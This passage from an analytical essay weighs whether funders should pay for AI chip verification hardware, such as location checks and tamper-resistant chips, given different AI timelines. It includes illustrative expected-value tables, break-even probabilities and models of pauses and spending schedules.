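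The published lead times support the short-timelines objection in the case of the most secure hardware. Fully tamper-proof chips would not be in wide use until the end of 2032 at the earliest, and the AI Futures Project thinks AI may well surpass top experts about five years before that. The money could also fund other work in the meantime. SFF's 2025 round recommended $548,000 for METR, whose assessment of Anthropic changed several forecasts the following year. The FlexHEG round would have paid for seven grants of that size.

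That comparison relies on hindsight, and it is a better argument against a large hardware budget than against a small one. The case against any funding also assumes that policy can't change the arrival date.

### Paying only for quick versions

Longview's call for proposals comes closest to funding only what can work on existing chips, but Longview was also interested in a FlexHEG organisation, so it hadn't ruled out more ambitious designs. Campos also thought it would be easier to persuade chip suppliers to add safety mechanisms before 2030, while there were few suppliers.

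Longview had another reason to prefer modest security. It thought that ordinary companies could be checked without special hardware, and that nothing was likely to stop an openly hostile state from tampering with its own chips. The hardware would matter most for owners who want to cheat but fear being caught, and for them tamper evidence and inspections may be enough. If Longview is right, the most secure designs, which take the longest to develop, may not be worth waiting for on any timeline, though FlexHEG's designers set a higher security standard.

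Hardware mechanisms that could be ready quickly also have limits. MIRI's catalogue *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a firmware update could restrict chips to approved functions, for instance by blocking training across more than 16 chips. A stricter system, in which chips run a task only after a verifier approves it, might take two to five years. The catalogue warns that this could be very difficult to make secure on existing hardware.

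### Verification as preparation for a halt

People with short timelines may also want better verification because it could give the world more time. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signatures, including those of Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. According to SiliconANGLE, the signatories believe these tools don't exist yet. Fortune (2026) reports that the tools would have to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

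In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz strongly endorsed the letter's request and stressed that it was for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. He has short timelines and wants this work done. But neither he nor the letter singles out chip hardware that is slow to develop, and the tools could include inspections and software.

In the earlier example, a 20% chance of an intervention raised a forecaster's probability of arrival after 2030 from 30% to 44%. If better verification raises the chance of an intervention to 25%, the probability becomes:

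0.25 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 47.5%

A funder who treats the 44% as fixed would miss this benefit. The benefit comes from making an agreement possible, so a mechanism has to be ready, or at least credible, before governments decide whether to sign.

MIRI wants governments to build an "Off Switch", its term for the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI worldwide, and then use it for an internationally coordinated halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Verification is a key part of the proposal because the two countries don't trust each other. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the proposal, Aaron Scher accepts that some verification methods may not work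 but urges governments to act swiftly.

The AI Futures Project also combines short timelines with a plan for a halt, in its *AI 2040* scenario. The plan is a recommendation to governments, so it doesn't show what the group thinks philanthropists should fund.

### A halt may not need new chips

A complete halt is easier to verify than a partial one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how an agreement could work with today's chips. Governments would move AI chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic would show what the chips were doing. If that left too much doubt about some of them, the operator would switch them off and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. As a last resort, the operator could cut the power to a whole facility.

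Better verification would let permitted work continue, which would make an agreement less expensive. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would increase the political will to adopt one. IFP, which is much less favourable to a halt, makes a similar point. It writes that with current technology, governments might have to rely on large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres, so "pacing" AI could become a euphemism for pausing it. Better tools would let them limit only the most dangerous activities.

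People who want a complete halt need sophisticated hardware mechanisms less than people who want a targeted slowdown. If they would accept shutting down data centres in 2028, inspections and the ability to cut power would give them much of what they want. Stopping only the largest training runs while hospitals and companies go on using AI requires a way to tell those activities apart. For supporters of a halt, the main value of chip mechanisms is that they might persuade supporters of a slowdown to sign an agreement.

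Chip mechanisms can't enforce some parts of a halt. A ban on dangerous research would also need whistleblowers, searches and code reviews, and a mechanism on new chips can't find old chips that a government has hidden.

Koopmanschap and Barten think detection will be the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous AI comes to need less compute. They cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Satellites can reliably find facilities that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Existing proposals are more about controlling chips that inspectors already know about than about finding the others.

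A funder who has short timelines and believes in a halt could therefore also pay for tracing chips through sales records, building permits and satellite images. This requires no new hardware, and the results would be useful on the first day of an agreement. Chips also get harder to trace as facilities shrink, which is a reason to start early.

### How long a pause could last

Cheaper monitoring might also help a pause survive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to stop advancing frontier AI. The follower can catch up through its own research and by learning from the leader. It has less to learn as the gap closes, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests.

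Each country must choose to join, pay for monitoring, and be able to respond if the other secretly resumes work. Cooperation can continue as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. But if compute grows during the pause, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to respond.

In Gan's example, cooperation can last until month 18.9. It can last until month 25.5 if the countries also carry out matching safety research that each can verify, and until month 31.8 if the cost of monitoring is halved. Cheaper monitoring therefore adds at least six months. These figures depend on the example's assumptions and aren't forecasts. The mechanism is plausible, though, because Koopmanschap and Barten also expect verification of chip activity to lower the cost of monitoring.

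If a pause began in January 2028, month 18.9 would fall in July 2029 and month 31.8 in August 2030. The earliest published date for tamper-evident retrofits with inspections is December 2029, too late for the shortest pause but in time to help a longer one. Fully tamper-proof hardware would arrive in month 59 at the earliest. Until then, other methods would have to sustain the agreement for almost five years, or governments would have to stop the growth in compute that makes the pause less stable.

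### Slow hardware as a hedge

A person with short timelines could still want a large funder to support hardware that takes a long time to develop, based on the general principle Campos defended. But he didn't apply it to chips, and SFF presented its FlexHEG round as urgent work, not as a hedge. The argument for treating the same hardware as a hedge in case AI arrives late became more relevant once the designers could no longer meet their 2027 target.

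For someone with short timelines, the value of this hedge depends partly on the chance of a halt. In the example with a 44% chance of arrival after 2030, 20 of those 44 points come from a deliberate delay. So in nearly half of the cases where hardware that is slow to develop might be ready, governments have already intervened and would have a strong reason to use it. Someone who thinks a halt is impossible would remove those 20 points, leaving only the 24 that come from AI turning out to be harder than expected.

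Two people with the same forecast for uninterrupted AI progress can therefore disagree about the hedge because they disagree about politics. The order of the work also matters, because if a halt has to begin in 2028, inspections and retrofits must make it possible, and hardware that takes longer to develop can only take over later. A funder who pays only for that hardware is relying on others to provide the early verification.

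### Distrust of control built into chips

Some disagreement would remain even if everyone knew when advanced AI would arrive. A chip that lets a government enforce a treaty might also let it watch or shut down its opponents. The 2024 funders tried to address this risk in the design. SFF's announcement required that no data leave a chip without the owner's permission, that several parties control changes to the rules, and that outsiders be able to inspect most of the designs. In *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) also wanted hardware that gives nobody a covert channel for surveillance.

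SFF hoped that such chips would remove the need for central registers, location tracking and even human inspections. But Longview put location checks among its top priorities, although it wanted them to reveal only which country a chip was in. It also warned that the possibility of back doors could be a serious barrier to trust.

An article from IFP argues that hardware verification avoids the choice between unchecked misuse and intrusive government oversight. On this view, distrust of governments is a reason to fund better chips. Short timelines make this position harder to defend, because the measures that could be ready by 2028 are mostly intrusive: registers, inspectors and cameras in data centres. People with longer timelines can wait for a design that protects privacy, but those who expect AI soon may have to accept those measures or have no verification.

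Privacy also doesn't settle who writes the rules. A chip can keep its owner's data secret and still enforce the rules of a government that abuses its power. SFF asked the evaluators in its Freedom Track to look out for this danger, and the track's 2026 description includes the question of how to avoid concentrations of authority. That concern evidently didn't stop them from backing MIRI, which wants governments to be able to halt AI worldwide. In 2025 the track's evaluators accounted for $1.561 million of the $1.607 million recommended for MIRI, though SFF noted that the tracks overlapped a good deal that year.

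## The calculation worked with numbers

Location checks are worth about the same whether AI timelines are short or long, but tamper-resistant hardware is worth about 2.6 times as much under long timelines as under short ones. These results come from putting illustrative numbers into the formula for expected value. The numbers follow the pattern of the evidence on lead times and politics, but nobody has measured them, and changing one can change which mechanism is worth more.

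### The inputs

The calculation divides the possible arrival dates for transformative AI into four periods. It uses three invented probability distributions to represent forecasters with different timelines, and assigns each mechanism one payoff per period.

| Illustrative input | By the end of 2028 | 2029–2030 | 2031–2035 | After 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, short distribution | 50% | 25% | 15% | 10% |
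| Probability, even distribution | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Probability, long distribution | 10% | 15% | 30% | 45% |
| Payoff of location checks | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Payoff of tamper-resistant hardware | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

A payoff is coverage multiplied by the chance of adoption and by the value of having the mechanism in force. Location checks working on every relevant chip have a value of 1. A payoff of 0.3 for location checks could come from 60% coverage and a 50% chance of adoption. For tamper-resistant hardware, a payoff of 0.8 could come from 50% coverage, a 40% chance of adoption and a value of 4, because chips whose activity can be verified would support agreements that location checks can't.

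Location checks have some value by 2028 because a first US requirement may begin around the end of 2027. Their payoff falls after 2035 because Chinese chips would probably make up more of the world's supply. Tamper-resistant hardware has a small payoff in 2029–2030, from early retrofits, and its largest payoff, 0.8, in 2031–2035. The 0.8 is generous because, based on published lead times, fully tamper-proof chips would not be in wide use before the end of 2032.

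### The scores

Each score is the sum of the four payoffs, each multiplied by the probability of its period. For tamper-resistant hardware on the short distribution:

0.50 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.205

| Distribution | Location checks | Tamper-resistant hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.100 + 0.075 + 0.045 + 0.020 = 0.240 | 0 + 0.025 + 0.120 + 0.060 = 0.205 |
| Even | 0.050 + 0.075 + 0.075 + 0.050 = 0.250 | 0 + 0.025 + 0.200 + 0.150 = 0.375 |
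| Long | 0.020 + 0.045 + 0.090 + 0.090 = 0.245 | 0 + 0.015 + 0.240 + 0.270 = 0.525 |

The scores for location checks differ by only about 4%. On the short distribution, 0.180 of the hardware's 0.205 value, or 88%, comes from cases where AI arrives after 2030, which make up a quarter of the probability. A funder with short timelines who pays for this hardware is therefore doing so almost entirely as a hedge against later arrival.

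The stable score for location checks depends on the Commerce Department acting on time. If the first requirement came a year late and the payoff by 2028 fell to zero, location checks would score 0.14 on the short distribution and 0.225 on the long one, so they too would be worth more to people with long timelines.

The scores leave out cost, which is much higher for hardware. They also measure the value of a whole mechanism, not of one more grant. Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, so further spending on location checks can only add value by making the rule take effect sooner or making it stronger.

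### The break-even probability

Suppose a forecaster puts probability q on arrival after 2030, and splits the probability equally between the two periods before 2031 and equally between the two after. Location checks then have an average payoff of 0.25 in both halves. Hardware averages 0.05 in the first half and 0.7 in the second. The two mechanisms are equally valuable when:

0.05 × (1 − q) + 0.7 × q = 0.25

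q = 0.20 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 31%

Hardware is worth more above a threshold of 31%. The equal split hardly affects this threshold, since dividing each half in the proportions of the short or long distribution instead gives 30% or 31%.

The payoff matters much more. If hardware had only a 20% chance of adoption after 2030 instead of 40%, its average payoff in that half would fall to 0.35 and the threshold would rise to:

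q = 0.20 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 67%

If the payoff fell below 0.25 (a little over a third of the original figure), location checks would be worth more on any timeline.

Published forecasts fall below, between and above the two thresholds. In late October 2026, the median date on Metaculus for the first general AI system was 8 November 2030, with a 50% chance of arrival between March 2028 and October 2036. That implies a little under a 50% chance of arrival after 2030. Halstead's August forecast for the automated coder gave about 35%, just over the lower threshold. Toby Ord's 80% is above both thresholds. Kokotajlo's August forecast for the automated coder, at under 10%, is clearly below both, and the AI Futures Project's November update could fall on either side of 31%.

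Surveys about narrower milestones imply a minimum probability that some other forecasters should give to transformative AI arriving after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. Transformative AI could presumably do such tasks, so this expert should give at least a 50% chance that it arrives after 2030. But the median superforecaster expected the same milestone in 2028, and METR's November findings make the experts' date look late.

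The value of q should also include the chance of a deliberate slowdown, which the AI Futures Project's forecasts leave out. If the chance of an intervention is 20%, as in earlier examples, a forecaster would reach the 31% threshold by putting only about 13% on arrival after 2030 without an intervention, and the 67% threshold by putting about 58% on it. For anyone whose forecast is in this middle range, finding out whether governments would adopt the hardware is more useful than moving a median date by a year.

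### What an early start adds

A funder could start a hardware project in January 2027 or wait until January 2029. With a six-year lead time, the mechanism would be ready in January 2033 or January 2035. Starting early therefore helps directly only if transformative AI arrives in 2033 or 2034. With either start date, the mechanism would be too late for an earlier arrival and ready for a later one.

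Under the even distribution, AI has a 5% chance of arriving in each year from 2031 to 2035. The early start therefore matters in 10% of cases, not in the 40% where AI arrives after 2032.

The six-year lead time also lowers the hardware's total value, because the mechanism would miss 2029–2032. If the payoff is still 0.8 in each remaining year up to 2035 and 0.6 afterwards, the scores are:

| Distribution | Start in 2027 | Start in 2029 | Gain from starting early | Chance AI arrives before 2029 |
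|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.132 | 0.084 | 0.048 | 50% |
| Even | 0.270 | 0.190 | 0.080 | 25% |
| Long | 0.414 | 0.318 | 0.096 | 10% |

Under the even distribution, a funder who credited the early start with the full 0.27 would overstate its benefit more than threefold. The break-even against location checks also rises from 31% to about 46%, close to the Metaculus figure.

Waiting has a benefit too. If AI arrives before 2029, the funder never pays for hardware that would have come too late. Suppose the project costs K, in the same units as the payoffs. Starting in 2027 is better if:

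gain from starting early > K × chance that AI arrives before 2029

On the short distribution, a project should start in 2027 only if it costs less than 0.096. A project that costs 0.05 should start then, but one that costs 0.12 should wait, even though its value of 0.132 would justify starting it if waiting were impossible. On the even and long distributions, any project worth starting in 2027 is better started then than in 2029.

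People with short timelines therefore have the strongest reason to delay expensive hardware, because they expect to learn soon whether it could have been ready in time. For AI safety spending in general, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* reaches the related conclusion that research on timelines could most help people already convinced that timelines are short, particularly if they are reducing their future capacity by spending quickly now.

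Investment returns strengthen the case for waiting. On the even distribution, an early start is better if it costs less than 0.27, but that threshold would fall to 0.21 if the funder's money grew by 10% a year. However, the funder benefits from saving the money only if they can use it elsewhere, which they will not have done if AI arrives in 2028 and the hardware budget is still unspent.

An early start can be worth more for a quick mechanism than for a slow one. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post about the AI Futures Project's proposed US–China deal, says the technology to monitor inspected data centres would take one to two years to prepare. With a two-year lead time, starting in 2027 instead of 2029 matters if AI arrives in 2029 or 2030. The even and short distributions both give that a 25% chance. For hardware that takes six years, the chance that AI arrives in the two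 years that matter is 10% under the even distribution and 6% under the short one.

### Why some work should wait

The general case for delay is that people see near problems more clearly than distant ones, which Ord calls nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. In 2014, he thought it quite plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, because it might address the wrong risk or somebody else might have done it anyway.

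A chip mechanism could fail in similar ways. An enclosure designed for a 2027 server may not fit a 2033 one. The companies that matter may also have changed, or developers may be training across so many small sites that counting large clusters is no longer useful. In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord adds that China may have invaded Taiwan by 2035, depriving the West of its largest source of chips. He advises people planning for long timelines to be less excited about approaches tailored to the details of today's world.

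This favours starting with work that will still be useful if the chips change. Tests of how well an enclosure resists attack, methods for checking a processor's design and agreed standards for inspections would carry over to new chips better than a finished device for one Nvidia product. Such work also costs less than equipping millions of chips, so it is more likely to pass the cost test above.

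### When serial work favours an early start

Ord also gives reasons to act early. Work that changes a field's direction, improves an organisation's abilities or brings in more people has more time to produce results if it happens sooner. Some tasks have serial depth, meaning that each stage must finish before the next can begin.

He was least certain about serial depth. Examples from business suggested that it required a head start of a couple of years at most. The case for a head start is stronger for chip mechanisms than for most research, because their design, manufacture and deployment largely have to happen in sequence, however much money is available.

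A short delay can also become a long one if a security feature just misses the deadline for one generation of chips and has to wait for the next. Changing the silicon of an AI chip takes more than two years, by one estimate based on conversations with chip companies, compared with a few months for some changes to the circuit board and one or two months for firmware. The simple calculation treats every month of delay alike, but a month matters much more if it makes a feature miss a generation.

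Early work could also make governments more willing to adopt the mechanism. Harack (2025) argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that near-term research and policy work can improve the prospects for later agreements by lowering their cost and easing security concerns. If starting in 2027 raised the payoff after 2035 from 0.6 to 0.66, the expected value under the even distribution would rise by 0.015, on top of the 0.08 gained from being ready sooner. This extra gain is modest, but it comes in worlds where the early start makes no difference in the simple calculation.

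For these reasons, Forethought warns that people can't always put off work for long timelines without losing something. In a 2026 article, Ord makes a rough guess that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it would remain their best about half the time after they took AI timelines into account. The best option is often several times better than the next, so it can lose much of its value and still be ahead.

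### How the stock of old chips changes the answer

Delay is more harmful because it adds to the stock of old, unprotected chips. If the stock doubles each year, delaying the first protected chips by two years quadruples the unprotected stock. In the earlier example, the stock would grow from 640 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2030 to 2.56 billion at the end of 2032.

The extra old chips can matter long after 2034. If they reduce the payoff after 2035 from 0.6 to 0.5, the gain from starting early rises from 0.08 to 0.105 under the even distribution, and from 0.096 to 0.141 under the long one.

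Inspections could reduce the problem but not solve it. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The missing 1.5% would equal about 10 million H100s in the smaller stock and 38 million in the larger one. The larger figure is nearly twice what manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025.

The argument is weaker if chips wear out quickly. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of a draft treaty, says that AI chips typically last only a few years. If so, chips from the early 2030s would matter much less if AI arrived in the 2040s. Delay would also add fewer unprotected chips if electricity shortages slowed growth in the number of chips. The case for starting early is strongest if growth stays fast and AI arrives in the mid-to-late 2030s, while the unprotected chips added by the delay still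 work.

### Models of early and late work

Diminishing returns can favour work on early AI arrival even if early arrival is unlikely. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, points out that only people working today can prepare for AI that arrives soon, while many people will be able to prepare for AI that arrives late. He compares safety work for AI arriving within 20 years with work for AI arriving in the following 50. His early period runs to 2035 and includes most of the dates that forecasters now debate.

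His first model assumes that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work, so one more unit of work adds less if the total is already large. The ratio of the value of early-scenario work to that of late-scenario work is:

ratio of probabilities × ratio of relevance × (total late-scenario work ÷ total early-scenario work)

Relevance measures how useful today's work would be when AI arrives. Median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute give a ratio of 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3. On these estimates, preparing for early arrival was about three times as valuable as preparing for late arrival, even though early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

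Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work attracts more work, so someone who makes a field 1% larger today also makes it 1% larger in every later year. The ratio becomes 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes late-scenario work about one and a half times as valuable as early-scenario work. He thought the truth lay between the two models, and he weakly favoured giving more attention to early arrival. The estimates varied enough that using a different person's numbers could reverse the result.

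The first model supports location checks and quick monitoring more than slow hardware, because hardware that isn't ready would be almost no help if AI arrives early. The second model gives a better reason to fund some hardware research now. If barely 50 people are working on technical AI verification, as IFP says, one more researcher increases the field by about 2%. That increase could be worth more than the researcher's own designs, provided the field keeps growing.

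### A model of how fast to spend

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes the trade-off for funders. Spending now makes it more likely that research will be ready if AI arrives soon, while saving earns returns that can pay for more research later.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, turn this into a model of a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety. Each year the funder divides it between research, influence over AI development and savings. Research and influence make the world better prepared, and the chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. A computer program then looks for the spending plan that maximises:

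U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt

Q(t) is the chance of success if AGI arrives at time t, p(t) is the probability that it arrives then, and d is a discount for other events that would make the work useless. The formula has much the same form as the sum for chip governance, except that here spending in one year changes the chance of success in all later years.

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were spending no more than 3%. The 35% rate assumed a median arrival date of 2030 and a problem that was hard to solve. With a median of 2040 and medium difficulty, the best rate was about 12% a year until 2030.

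The estimates of how quickly the benefits fade can help with timing a hardware campaign. Influence loses about a quarter of its value each year, as companies rise and fall and more groups compete for attention, while research loses about 3%. After three years, research would retain 91% of its value but influence only 47%. This suggests paying for engineering first and saving much of the lobbying budget until a design is nearly ready for governments to require. These are rough guesses. Cook writes that he spent at least five minutes on each of the model's inputs, but sometimes no more. A design tied to one generation of chips would also lose value faster than research in general.

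In the model, funders should also spend faster if research is highly serial, which supports an early start on hardware. But the same is true if research is easy to divide among many people, and Cook and Corlouer had not yet explained the serial result.

In the model, betting on long timelines is usually not worthwhile if AGI will probably arrive soon. The exceptions are cases where success is unlikely at first but becomes much more likely after decades of preparation, and other risks are low. But that bet mainly means saving money for later, whereas starting slow hardware projects in 2027 means spending now for a later benefit, so the model doesn't rule them out. The model also assumes that spending can't affect the date AGI arrives, so it leaves out any benefit from making a slowdown easier to verify.

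Two other assumptions could change the worked example. If AI shortens the lead time for hardware, the hardware becomes more valuable on short timelines and can outscore location checks at a lower probability that transformative AI arrives after 2030, although waiting also does less harm if the speed-up comes soon. If the mechanisms stay useful after transformative AI arrives, for instance because governments still need to verify limits on more powerful systems, hardware that misses the arrival date keeps some of its value and its score depends less on timelines.
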